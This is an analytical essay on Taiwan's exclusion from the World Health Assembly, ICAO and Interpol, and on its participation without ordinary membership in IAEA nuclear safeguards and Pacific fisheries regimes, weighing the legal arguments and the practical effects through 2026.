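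Taiwan thus lost its seat when the yearly invitation did not come. Nobody at WHO proposed removing Taiwan, and there was no decision it could appeal against. The Central American Parliament, by contrast, had to vote to expel Taiwan, so its members had to take a public position. If Taiwan had been a standing observer at the Assembly, Beijing would have needed support to remove it. Because Taiwan was invited one year at a time, its friends now need support to bring it back, and they have failed every year.

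The seat was weak even while Taiwan held it, because the invitation had to be renewed each year. Beijing could reconsider its consent every spring, so it could easily use the seat to put pressure on a new Taiwanese government. The invitations stopped because Taiwan's voters had chosen a president whom Beijing distrusted, and Taiwan's conduct in Geneva had little to do with it.

### Who may invite Taiwan

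In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States, Germany and six other states asked Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to invite Taiwan. WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, replied that directors-general issue invitations only when member states clearly support them. He said members had "divergent views" on Taiwan, so Tedros had no mandate to invite it and the assembly would have to decide, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member states submit proposal to invite Taiwan to World Health Assembly*.

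Yu-Jie Chen (2020) disagrees, arguing in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* that the director-general plainly has discretion to invite Taiwan under the assembly's rules of procedure and its practice from 2009 to 2016. The American government took the same view.

Talmon, a professor of international law in Bonn, defends WHO and goes further than Solomon did. He points out that the assembly, not the director-general, decided on politically charged invitations to Palestine and to national liberation movements. He also argues that even the assembly could not invite Taiwan against Beijing's will. Under its constitution, WHO needs a government's consent to invite that country's national organisations, and he reasons that this must apply even more strongly to part of a state's territory.

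Talmon's precedents support Solomon's view that the assembly should decide. Talmon's argument from consent is weaker because it works only if WHO has already accepted that Taiwan is part of China. He thinks it has, but Resolution 25.1 settles who represents China and does not mention Taiwan.

Solomon's explanation also fits badly with what happened in 2009. By then members had been divided over Taiwan for twelve years and the assembly had never voted to admit it, but Chan invited it anyway. By 2020 Taiwan had more public support from Western governments than at any time in the 1990s, but it had lost Beijing's consent. In practice, a director-general seems to have a mandate to invite Taiwan when China does not object.

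### The assemblies of 2025 and 2026

Every year, Taiwan's allies still propose inviting it as an observer. They write to the director-general asking for an extra agenda item, and the assembly's General Committee recommends whether to add it. WHO's *Proposal for supplementary agenda item* (2024) lists requests from 11 states that year, including Belize and Tuvalu. In the full assembly, two speakers then argue for the proposal and two against it, and the president announces the outcome.

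In May 2025 Belize and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines spoke in favor of Taiwan, and China and Pakistan spoke against. Taiwan's allies had usually praised its public health record, but this time they argued mainly that Resolution 2758 did not entitle China to represent the Taiwanese. The assembly's president, the Philippine health secretary Teodoro Herbosa, accepted the committee's recommendation to leave the item on Taiwan off the agenda.

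Taiwan News reported that 15 countries had voiced support that year, in addition to 11 of Taiwan's allies. But Reuters' *World Health Organization countries don't invite Taiwan to annual assembly* noted that no major Western country signed the proposal or spoke in favour of it. The Taipei Times reported that, on the assembly's first day, Germany, France, Japan and New Zealand did call for Taiwan's participation. Apparently they were willing to support participation in their own speeches but left the formal request to small states that already have no relations with Beijing.

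On 11 May 2026, a week before the assembly opened, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would not approve Taiwan's participation (Zhou 2026, *Taiwan's participation in WHA stopped*). On 18 May Palau and Paraguay spoke for a proposal to invite Taiwan, and China and Pakistan spoke against it. China's delegate said that his country did not agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Reuters 2026, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*). The Dominican health minister, who was presiding, left the proposal off the agenda, and Taiwan missed its tenth assembly in a row (Focus Taiwan, *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*).

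The United States could not help Taiwan from within the Assembly. It had left WHO on 22 January and had no plans to attend even as an observer, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan Again Not Invited to WHA, US Supports Taiwan's Meaningful Participation* (2026).

Beijing says that most governments support its position and that some have written to the director-general to say so. In September 2026 SETN described what it called a suspected internal Chinese document, which suggested that Beijing had drafted a joint letter for friendly governments to sign. If the document is genuine, the letters would be weaker evidence of how strongly those governments support Beijing's position, though the governments still chose to sign.

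### Does exclusion harm health?

Taiwan's supporters argue that keeping it out endangers everyone. In an April letter to Tedros, the World Medical Association (2026), which represents doctors' organisations, called the exclusion "potentially dangerous for future global health security". Beijing says it is a lie that the exclusion leaves a gap. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026) that China approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities in the past year, and that Taiwan exchanges information freely under the health regulations.

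SARS is the best evidence of harm, because WHO's experts came late during a deadly outbreak. No one can say how many lives they would have saved by coming sooner, and Taiwan's own health administration was also unprepared for the disease. In 2003 Taiwan lacked a quick way to get help. The 2005 understanding and the 2009 arrangement were meant to provide one, and neither required Taiwan to have a seat at the assembly.

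The case of COVID-19 is less clear. *Building a more comprehensive global framework*, a 2025 position paper from Taipei, says that Taiwan recognised a new epidemic in China at the end of 2019 and promptly notified WHO, which did not take the warning seriously. On this account, Taiwan reached WHO, and the problem was WHO's response. An observer's seat at a meeting in May would hardly have changed that, although regular contact might have made officials more inclined to listen. Taiwan contained the virus well in the first months of 2020. Its allies cited this success as a reason to invite it, but the success also makes it harder to argue that exclusion had left Taiwan defenceless.

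Beijing's reply is weakest on routine technical work. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times that Taiwan applied to attend 187 WHO technical meetings between 2009 and 2019 and was invited to 57, and that WHO mostly gave no reason for refusing. That is a refusal rate of about 70 per cent. Taiwan was an observer at the assembly for eight of those eleven years, so observer status evidently did not bring much technical access. The position paper gives an average of seven meetings a year from 2012 to 2024. Beijing's figure of 18 counts people, not meetings, and doesn't show how many applicants it turned down.

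An invitation can also come too late to use. Taiwan News reported that Taiwan could not send anyone to a consultation in Beijing on the composition of flu vaccines because it received its letter at one in the morning on the day of the meeting.

Taiwan has better access to WHO than to most UN bodies. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former chief lawyer, told Health Policy Watch that WHO is probably the only organisation in the UN system that has contacts with Taiwan. In 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, commended WHO for involving Taiwan more in its technical work over the previous year, according to The Standard's *Taiwan says may be hard to attend WHO assembly*. China and Pakistan have said that they do not object to Taiwanese experts attending technical meetings.

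Talmon dismisses the health argument as a "smoke screen" for a campaign to raise Taiwan's political status. He adds that WHO has had gaps in its coverage before, since it left out the whole Chinese mainland until 1972. He is partly right about Taipei's motives, given how the campaign began. But missing a meeting on vaccines does the same practical harm whatever Taipei's reasons for applying.

The gap affects other countries too. Taiwan is not a party to the health regulations, so WHO cannot hold it to them, and its neighbours have to trust its authorities to report outbreaks and contain them. Ping-Kuei Chen finds that this has worked because Taiwan follows WHO's standards voluntarily, partly to show that it deserves a place. In his view, Taiwan's good record weakens its case, because other governments see little danger in leaving it out. He also notes that Taiwan got much of its information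 about WHO from American officials who took part in the organisation's work. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so Taiwan has lost some of that help.

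## Exclusion from ICAO and Interpol

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets worldwide rules for civil flights. National police forces exchange information through Interpol. Taiwan belongs to neither. It attended one ICAO assembly, in 2013, under an even looser arrangement than the one it used to have at the World Health Assembly, and it has had no place at Interpol since 1984.

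Resolution 2758 applies directly to ICAO because ICAO is part of the UN system. Interpol is outside that system and kept Taipei as a member for 13 years after the resolution, according to the volume edited by Börjesson and Chen.

### Who may join ICAO

Only states can join the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty. Article 92 opens it to UN members, states associated with them, and states that stayed neutral in the Second World War. Under Article 93, any other state needs the UN's approval and a four-fifths vote of ICAO's assembly.

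ICAO membership does not require UN membership. Switzerland belonged to ICAO for more than fifty years before it joined the UN in 2002, and the Cook Islands belongs to ICAO without being a UN member. News reports often leave this out. OCAC News, for instance, says that Taiwan is not a UN member and "therefore" not part of ICAO. Neither precedent helps Taiwan much, because it would still need the votes of four-fifths of ICAO's 193 members, or about 155, and the UN's approval.

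The drafters in Chicago had no reason to create an aviation version of the separate customs territory, because the Republic of China was one of the founders. Such a category would have been possible, since Taiwan runs its airspace as fully as its customs border. The Republic of China held China's seat until November 1971, when ICAO's Council recognised Beijing's representatives instead. The Council, the group of states that governs ICAO between assemblies, grew to 40 members in November 2026, according to *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026). Its members include China and also Belize, which recognises Taipei.

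### A guest in Montreal

Ma Ying-jeou's government began asking for a place at ICAO in 2009, on the same terms it had just won at the World Health Assembly. In the Taipei Times in 2012, Jerry Hsiao and I-Chun Hsiao argued that those terms strictly fitted only three of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, including ICAO. They thought this partly explained why Beijing was fairly receptive. China's president, Hu Jintao, had just told a former Taiwanese vice-president that Beijing would "seriously study" how Taiwan could take part in ICAO "in an appropriate way".

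In September 2013 the head of Taiwan's civil aviation administration attended ICAO's assembly in Montreal as a guest of the Council's president, Roberto Kobeh González. ICAO invites its member states and many international organisations to these assemblies, according to its page *Assembly 42nd Session*, but Taiwan attended as neither. The personal invitation meant nobody had to decide what kind of entity Taiwan was, but it gave Taiwan no assurance of attending the next assembly, normally three years later.

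ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its next assembly, which opened in September 2016, four months after Tsai Ing-wen took office. ICAO's spokesman said that the agency followed the UN's one-China policy and that the arrangements made for 2013 did not exist this time. Beijing described the earlier invitation as a special arrangement based on the 1992 Consensus, which Tsai did not accept. Eight months after the ICAO assembly, the World Health Assembly also met without Taiwan.

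Taipei has since asked for guest status again. Before the September 2025 assembly, the government said it would send a team to Montreal whether or not ICAO invited it, the Taipei Times reported. Ho Shu-ping, the head of the aviation administration, was to lead the team and write to the Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, according to Taiwan News. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) in Washington also wrote to Sciacchitano, and the American Institute in Taiwan publicly urged him and ICAO's secretary-general to admit Taiwan as the president's guest. Just before the assembly, Taiwanese officials held a news conference in Ottawa with two Canadian members of parliament from opposing parties.

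None of this produced an invitation. Delegates from 192 member states took part, a record according to ICAO (2025), while the Taiwanese campaigned outside.

### Running an airspace from outside

Aviation authorities divide the world's airspace into flight information regions. In each one, a single authority controls air traffic and warns pilots about weather and other hazards. Taiwan alone runs the Taipei region, which handled 1.64 million flights in 2024 and more than 1.85 million in 2019, before the pandemic, according to OCAC News. ICAO's own list of location codes includes the region as RCAA. Controllers in Taipei hand aircraft over to colleagues in Japan, the Philippines, Hong Kong and mainland China every day, because otherwise there would be a gap in air traffic control in some of Asia's busiest airspace.

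Taiwan also applies ICAO's technical standards, which are easy to get because ICAO sells the annexes containing them to anyone. Foreign regulators, airlines and industry associations help too. ICAO does not audit Taiwan's safety oversight as it does its members', but the US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it gives Taiwan a passing grade.

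Taiwan has no part in writing ICAO's rules. ICAO sends draft amendments to its members for comment, and its specialists debate the details in panels and working groups. Taiwanese officials see only the result and have to work out the reasoning themselves, often with less time to prepare. In *A call to support Taiwan's participation in ICAO* (Chen), Taiwan's transport minister asked for access to technical meetings and other ICAO mechanisms as well as the assembly. The technical meetings would be more useful to Taiwan's air traffic controllers, though the assembly gets most of the publicity.

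### The route down the strait

Taiwan's supporters most often cite the dispute over M503, an air route running north to south through the Taiwan Strait. The route comes within about eight kilometres of the median line, an unofficial boundary that military aircraft from both sides once mostly respected. Taipei Times quoted the Canadian legislator Judy Sgro, who gave China's use of M503 as a reason Taiwan's participation in ICAO was "more critical than ever".

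Beijing announced the route in January 2015. Taipei objected, and after talks Beijing moved the flight path six nautical miles west and opened it only to southbound aircraft. In January 2018, without Taipei's agreement, Beijing opened it to northbound aircraft and also opened three connecting routes. Two of these lead towards the mainland cities opposite Taiwan's outlying islands of Matsu and Kinmen. In February 2024 Beijing cancelled the six-mile shift. Taipei argues that ICAO's rules require neighbouring authorities to coordinate such changes. Beijing answers that the route lies inside the region controlled from Shanghai, and that it needs the extra capacity to relieve congestion.

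Passengers lost flights in 2018 because Taipei retaliated by withholding approval for 176 extra round trips that two mainland airlines had planned for the Lunar New Year, when many Taiwanese who work in China go home. The larger fear is that Taiwan's air force now has less time to tell an airliner from a military aircraft. That risk is plausible, but no accident has resulted from it.

A guest's seat at ICAO also seems unlikely to have helped. Beijing announced M503 16 months after Taiwan attended the Montreal assembly, while Taiwan had a president who was on good terms with Beijing. Taipei won its concession in direct talks and lost it after those talks broke down. Direct contact can still work even when relations are bad. In April 2023, Beijing gave notice that it would close airspace north of Taiwan for three days, then cut the closure to 27 minutes after Taipei protested.

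### Permission to fly

Two cases in 2026 did more obvious damage. President Lai Ching-te had to postpone a trip to Eswatini, Taiwan's only ally in Africa, planned for 22 April, after Mauritius and the Seychelles withdrew permission for his aircraft, according to *賴清德專機遭撤飛航許可 美國動起來促ICAO要求非洲兩小國解釋* (顏, 2026). The article attributes their decision to Chinese pressure.

Part of the airspace covered by the ban was international, and the two countries only administer it, the German aviation site airliners.de reported in *Überflugsperre für Taiwans Präsidenten*. In a paper for the Council's November session, the United States asked ICAO to affirm that a state controlling traffic over the high seas has no sovereign rights there and may not use that role for political ends. Beijing rejected the move. The United States also wanted ICAO to investigate the two countries' conduct, according to Arab Times'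 *US takes China dispute over Taiwan flight restrictions to UN aviation body* (2026).

Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council must consider any matter that a member state refers to it. Because Taiwan is excluded from ICAO, it can't refer anything, so its complaint had to wait until a friendly government took it up, about seven months after the planned flight.

Membership would not have guaranteed Taiwan a remedy. When Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states closed their airspace to Qatar in 2017, Qatar, a full member, took its case to the ICAO Council. ICAO helped arrange emergency routes over the Gulf within a couple of months, but the legal case was still going when the governments settled their dispute in 2021.

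The other incident affected ordinary passengers. On 25 October 2026 Taiwan's two largest airlines stopped flying over Pakistan, and many of their flights between Asia and Europe went over Russia instead, according to Orient Aviation's *Pakistan closes its airspace to airlines from Taiwan* (2026). Pakistan's defence minister said his country followed the one-China policy and allowed only mainland airlines. Dunya News' *Pakistan closes airspace to Taiwanese airlines under One-China policy* (2026) noted that this was stricter than Beijing's own practice, because China lets Taiwanese airlines use its airspace. Bloomberg called it the first such ban by any country, according to The Express Tribune's *In support of One-China policy, Pakistan bans Taiwanese airlines* (2026).

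Pakistan seems to have lifted its overflight ban on Taiwanese carriers within about a week, according to ch-aviation's *Pakistan restores overflight rights to Taiwan carriers*. Flights did have to detour while the ban lasted, but that is weak evidence about the effects of Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO, because Pakistan was acting on its view of Taiwan's status, and governments also close their airspace to fellow ICAO members.

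The broader claim that Taiwan's absence makes flying less safe remains unproved, and its supporters weaken it when they praise Taiwan's record. The Baltic Times' *The importance of Taiwan's inclusion in ICAO for global aviation safety* describes Taiwan's compliance with ICAO's standards as consistent and steadfast. If so, the exclusion has so far made extra work for Taiwan's officials and left Taiwan without a say or a place to complain, but it has not visibly made passengers less safe.

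### The Interpol vote of 1984

Interpol's constitution has looser membership rules than the Chicago Convention. Under Article 4, "any country" may propose an official police body for membership, and the general assembly admits it by a two-thirds majority. The constitution does not define a country or mention membership of the UN. Article 2 commits the organisation to "the widest possible mutual assistance between all criminal police authorities". Chiu (2026), the head of Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, quotes this on Taiwan's behalf in *Connecting global law enforcement capabilities to jointly create a seamless security architecture*.

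In September 1984 Interpol's general assembly, meeting in Luxembourg, admitted the People's Republic and recognised it as China's only representative. Interpol offered to let the Taiwanese police stay. By the usual account, they would become a branch of Beijing's bureau, under a name that placed Taiwan in China, and would lose their vote but could still contact other countries' police directly. Taipei refused these terms and left Interpol.

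In 1981 Taipei gave up its name at the Olympics but got equal status in return. Interpol wanted it to accept a lower rank as well as the new name. Hong Kong has that rank today. According to the Hong Kong Police, its commissioner led a delegation to the 2025 general assembly that formed part of China's national delegation. Hong Kong's officers do get Interpol's data through this arrangement. Taiwan's police might have kept better access had they accepted Interpol's terms in 1984, but their government would have conceded that they answered to Beijing, which was untrue.

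Taiwan tried again in 2016, after the US Congress passed a law telling the State Department to seek observer status for it at Interpol. Interpol replied that its 1984 assembly had recognised Beijing as China's sole representative, so it could not let Taiwan observe. Interpol refused another request in 2018, and Lai Ching-te, then Taiwan's premier, blamed China (Focus Taiwan, *Premier blames Interpol rejection on China*, 2018).

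Interpol's 1984 decision about which police force represents China is a weak reason for refusing Taiwan observer status, because an observer does not take a member's seat. Interpol's General Regulations have long allowed observers from police bodies that are not members. Those rules also required the host country to join in the invitation, so any host could veto it.

### Marrakech and Hong Kong

Interpol's 2025 assembly met in Marrakech in November, with more than 800 delegates from 179 countries. Interpol's *Together Against Crime* reported that the delegates elected Wang Yong of China as vice-president for Asia and that the next assembly would be in Hong Kong. Taiwan Today's *MOFA urges Interpol to include Taiwan* (2025) recorded that eight of Taiwan's diplomatic allies spoke up for it in various ways. Taiwan's foreign ministry accused Interpol of putting politics before its mission.

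With China as host, Taiwan had even less chance in 2026. On 4 November, almost four weeks before the assembly opened, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that Taiwan, as part of China, had no right to join. She added that China and Interpol had already made "proper arrangements" for Taiwan, and that Taiwan's police had "unimpeded channels" to the national bureaus of every member, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has no right to join Interpol* (2026). She was probably referring to the terms of 1984.

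About 740 delegates from some 160 countries came to Hong Kong for Interpol's General Assembly, and a Chinese state councillor attended the opening, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Hong Kong hosts INTERPOL General Assembly for the first time* (2026). On the last day, the delegates unanimously made the Silver Notice, which police use to trace criminals' assets in other countries, a permanent type of police alert, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). Taiwan has a serious problem with cross-border fraud and would have obvious uses for the notice.

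### Police work without the network

Interpol members exchange most of their information through I-24/7, a secure system that connects their national bureaus with one another and with Interpol's databases. With it, a border officer can check a passport against the list of stolen ones in seconds. Taiwan has no direct connection. In October 2026 its envoy in New Zealand asked for one so that police could share crime intelligence in real time, Newtalk reported.

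Taiwan makes do with a mix of other contacts. It posts police liaison officers abroad and asks friendly police forces to pass on information from Interpol's files. AIT and TECRO signed an agreement on legal assistance in 2002, which lets prosecutors in Taiwan and the United States request evidence from each other. Taiwan joined the American visa-waiver programme in 2012, which required it to report lost and stolen passports to the US authorities. Even Beijing and Taipei have an agreement on fighting crime together, which semi-official bodies signed in 2009, though it works less well when relations are bad.

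Taiwan also holds its own international police forum. At the June 2026 forum, Eswatini's police chief backed Taiwan's bid to take part in Interpol, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency in *參與國際刑警組織 史國王家警察總署總長力挺台灣* (2026). A Taiwanese police official said afterwards that the forum had widened Taiwan's network and helped with cross-border cases, the agency reported.

These contacts can be enough for a large investigation. In July 2016 a gang used malware to make cash machines at Taiwan's First Commercial Bank pay out about 83 million Taiwan dollars (then about 2.6 million US dollars). Most of the suspects left the country within days, but Taiwanese police caught three and recovered most of the money. In 2018 Spanish police arrested the man they believed led the wider group, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, listed the Taiwanese authorities among those who had helped.

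That case supports Beijing's argument fairly well, but police around the world will make an effort for a spectacular bank robbery. The system matters more for routine checks, where nobody will telephone a colleague about one passport. For those checks, Taiwan depends on someone else's goodwill and working hours. Taiwan can ask for help through the "unimpeded channels" Beijing describes, but nobody has to answer quickly.

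It is hard to say how much crime goes unstopped because of Taiwan's exclusion from Interpol. Taiwan gets Interpol's information second-hand, so some delay is certain. But there are few public, verifiable cases in which a late notice let a suspect escape, and claims of a dangerous gap in the global network usually rest more on reasoning than on a count of incidents. Police forces have reasons to keep such failures quiet, so the scarcity of known cases doesn't prove that the gap is harmless.

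Observer status at Interpol might not give Taiwan access to the organization's databases, training and working groups. Taiwan's representative in Canberra argued that it would in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Taiwan's INTERPOL Exclusion*, but the right to attend a yearly assembly does not itself include any of these. Interpol gives police access to its databases mainly through members' national bureaus, so Taiwan would need a separate agreement on data. It could ask for that agreement without observer status, and the agreement would be more useful for practical police work.

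### Charter, secretariat or votes

ICAO's charter, the Chicago Convention, is a real obstacle to membership, since even a sympathetic Council could not turn Taiwan into a state that the UN approves of. The charter does not, however, explain why Taiwan was not a guest in 2016, because its wording was the same in 2013, when Taiwan attended. Members did not vote on the matter in either year, but by 2016 Beijing no longer consented to Taiwan's attendance.

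Some of Taiwan's supporters blame officials inside the organisations. Luszczykiewicz-Mendis and Mendis, in the volume by Börjesson and Chen, argue that Beijing gains influence by placing Chinese nationals in senior posts and by promoting sympathetic foreigners. ICAO had a Chinese secretary-general, Fang Liu, from 2015 to 2021. In 2020, the agency blocked social media users who asked about Taiwan's exclusion. In *The U.S. Is Right to Support Taiwan's Participation in International Organizations*, Schaefer (2024) cites the blocking as an abuse of authority.

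Liu's nationality may explain the blocking, but it does not explain the exclusion well. The Council's president, who in 2016 was a Nigerian, decided whom to invite, and Taiwan stayed out after a Colombian succeeded Liu. Interpol turned Taiwan down before a Chinese vice-minister, Meng Hongwei, became its president in November 2016, and did so again in 2018, after Beijing had arrested him. Officials of any nationality have good reason not to offend a large member by inviting a guest it opposes.

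Members' votes matter more at Interpol than at ICAO, because Interpol's constitution leaves "country" undefined and lets the assembly decide. In 2017 the assembly admitted Palestine, which is not a full UN member, by 75 votes to 24, although the United States and Israel objected. Schaefer concludes from Palestinian successes that a determined campaign can overcome a major power's opposition. But well over a hundred states already recognised Palestine before that vote, while only about a dozen recognise Taiwan. Even Kosovo, which roughly half the world's states recognise, fell short of the required two-thirds when it applied to Interpol the following year, with 68 votes to 51.

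## Duties without ordinary membership in nuclear safeguards and fisheries

Taiwan's absence from ICAO and Interpol mostly harms Taiwan, because its air traffic controllers and police try to follow international practice anyway. But if Taiwan built a nuclear bomb or its boats overfished the Pacific, other governments would suffer too, so they wanted binding promises rather than goodwill, even though most of them did not recognise Taiwan's government.

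### How inspections outlived the seat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include accounts of nuclear material, cameras, seals and inspections. The ROC was a member until late 1971. On 27 September that year, members elected "China", which then meant Taipei, to the agency's governing board, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). Four weeks later the UN gave China's seat to Beijing, and on 9 December the agency's board did the same.

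The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the ROC and the United States signed an agreement on inspections in Taiwan three days before Taipei lost its place in the agency. The IAEA's board had approved the plan in February. The agency published the agreement as INFCIRC/158, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). A separate 1969 agreement covered a research reactor that Canada was supplying.

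The agency then had to decide whether it could keep inspecting a place whose government it no longer recognised. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (1972) describes the argument. Romania had proposed the December resolution, and its diplomats thought inspections violated it. The agency's inspector general and lawyers replied that its agreements with Taiwan were still valid and had to be applied. They also worried that the Canadian reactor would soon produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The agency counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

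According to summaries of telegrams in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Canada asked the agency to inspect the reactor even though it had recognised Beijing in 1970, and its embassy told China's foreign ministry that inspections needed to continue. Beijing's ambassador in Vienna had demanded an end to all contact with Taipei, including inspections. But Beijing made no formal request, and the Romanians advised against raising the matter at the board while Beijing showed so little interest in the agency.

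The agency decided to treat its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental and to apply the old agreements on that basis. The inspections continued after Beijing joined in 1984.

### Who owes what under INFCIRC/158

Under the agreement, the ROC may not use any listed item for "any military purpose", which is broader than a ban on nuclear weapons. The list covers reactors, equipment and material supplied by the United States, and whatever Taiwan makes or uses in them. Fuel from another country therefore goes on the list once operators load it into a US-supplied reactor. Plutonium counts as listed as soon as it forms, even before anyone reports it.

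The United States makes the same promise about plutonium and enriched uranium that Taiwan sends back to it. The agency must apply safeguards to everything on the two governments' lists. Washington and Taipei report shipments jointly, normally within two weeks of arrival. The agency then has 30 days to list the items or say that it can't safeguard them.

Taiwan files regular accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare these with what they find and report to the agency, which draws the conclusions and sends both governments updated lists at least once a year. If the board finds a breach, it notifies both governments and demands a correction. The board can also use the penalties in the agency's statute, which provides for a report to the UN Security Council, where Beijing has a veto.

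In a dispute among all three parties, each names an arbitrator, and those three choose two more. The tribunal's decisions bind all the parties. Taipei therefore formally has the same standing as Washington and the agency, although it's hard to know how an arbitration would go now that the agency treats Taiwan's authorities as non-governmental.

Washington kept its own right to inspect but suspended it for items on Taiwan's list. If the agency can no longer safeguard an item, it must remove that item from the list, and the American right revives. This probably made the arrangement easier for Beijing to tolerate, because if Beijing had forced the agency out, American officials could have taken over the inspections, and Taiwan would have had more official contact with Washington.

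Any party can leave the safeguards agreement with six months' notice, but plutonium already produced stays under safeguards until the agency releases it. Otherwise, the agreement lasts as long as the American-Taiwanese nuclear cooperation agreement of 1955 or whatever replaces it. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 kept existing agreements with Taipei in force. Since 2014, a new cooperation agreement between AIT and TECRO has banned Taiwan from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. Few other American partners have accepted such a ban.

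### A footnote among the states

The IAEA avoids listing Taiwan as a state by putting it in a footnote. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China." The next footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any country or territory. Taipei rejects the name "Taiwan, China" elsewhere, but it still admits the agency's inspectors.

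In its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 74 states, and a footnote adds Taiwan to them. This is the best finding the agency gives. It means inspectors saw no sign that anyone had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

A state normally needs two agreements to qualify for that finding. One covers all its nuclear material, and the other, called an additional protocol, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. INFCIRC/158 is an older type of agreement that covers only listed items. Only three states still had such agreements in 2023, and the agency drew a narrower conclusion for them.

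Taiwan gets the broader conclusion partly because it accepted the additional protocol's measures in 1998, through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator, now the Nuclear Safety Commission, and the agency. The letters extended the inspectors' powers without any government having to sign a new treaty with the ROC. The commission's page *IAEA* says that most of the agency's members took longer to accept the measures. It also mentions unannounced inspections and a nuclear expert the regulator has posted to Taiwan's office in Austria since 1995.

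The latest statement, for 2025, came out in June 2026. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and, counted separately, Taiwan, according to a summary by Japan's nuclear regulator. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission had already counted 19 such years in a row in its review of 2025. It also held a safeguards seminar with the agency that year.

Inspectors may soon have more to do in Taiwan. Its last two working reactors, at Maanshan, went offline in 2024 and 2025 when their licences expired. In September 2026 the regulator finished reviewing a restart plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). In November, Taiwanese voters voted to end the nuclear phase-out, and one reactor could be running again in two years, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026). Safeguards apply even if neither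 restarts, because used fuel contains plutonium.

Taiwan keeps this clean record by meeting its duties, but it has no say over the rules, no vote in the agency, and no part in judging anyone else's compliance. A commentary in Defense One (2020) argued that membership was out of reach because many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, support China. Still, international inspectors have been entering sensitive sites in Taiwan for more than fifty years, which is relevant to any plan to inspect its chip factories.

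### How Washington stopped the weapons work

Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working on a bomb. Taipei started looking for a way to build one after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Canadian reactor began running in 1973 and was similar to the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The institute that ran the reactor also worked on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel.

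After American diplomats confronted Taipei in 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent nuclear fuel. Washington was not satisfied and in 1977 made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory and temporarily shut down the reactor.

The institute later resumed some of the work. In January 1988 its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then pressed Taipei to close the reactor permanently, and Taipei complied. The United States had ended diplomatic relations nine years earlier, but it still had leverage because Taiwan depended on it for arms and power station fuel.

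Inspections made Taiwan's nuclear weapons work harder to hide, but the decisive evidence in 1988 came from a spy. Scientists can do much of the design work for a bomb without touching nuclear material, so inspectors who count material may miss it. The United States could also threaten to withhold nuclear fuel and security support from Taiwan, while the International Atomic Energy Agency could not. A guarantor with less power over Taiwan would have added much less to the agreement.

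Safeguards also do little about trade in other sensitive goods. The Nautilus Institute's *A black hole in the global nonproliferation regime* describes cases of goods useful for weapons programmes reaching third parties from or through Taiwan. In 2007, for example, Taiwanese authorities discovered 14 transactions by a single trading company. Taiwan lies where major shipping routes meet, so other governments depend on its customs officers as well as its reactor operators.

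### What a fishing entity is

The United States also helped to put Taiwan's fishing boats under international rules. In March 1991, AIT and the predecessor of TECRO held talks in Hawaii on driftnets in the North Pacific, according to a letter in a treaty collection from the US Marine Mammal Commission. Driftnets can be tens of kilometres long and catch almost anything that swims into them. The proposed agreement contained a regulatory and a monitoring programme. The letter cited a UN General Assembly resolution on driftnets, so Taiwan, which had no seat at the UN, was discussing a UN standard with Washington.

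Bilateral agreements are a poor way to manage tuna, which swim through the waters of many countries and across the high seas. On the high seas, generally only the government that registers a ship can police it. Taiwan has one of the world's largest long-distance fishing fleets, so a conservation treaty that left it out would have left many boats outside its limits. Owners from other countries could also have escaped the limits by registering their boats in Taiwan.

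A clause in the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement extends it, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". According to the *Chengchi Law Review* (2007), a Taiwanese law journal, this was the first treaty to use the term "fishing entity". The agreement doesn't define the term further. In practice it means Taiwan, whose government controls a fleet but lacks recognition from most states.

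The test is whether the authorities control the activity, as it is for a separate customs territory in the WTO. Taiwan still cannot become a party to the Fish Stocks Agreement. The clause was useful mainly because it gave later negotiators a term that a UN conference had already accepted.

### Bound by the regime, not the treaty

Negotiators used the term in the convention that set up the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). A treaty document sent to the U.S. Senate describes the tuna fisheries the commission manages as the largest and most valuable in the world. Delegates adopted the convention in Honolulu on 4 September 2000. Taiwan had taken part in the negotiations as "Chinese Taipei" since at least 1997.

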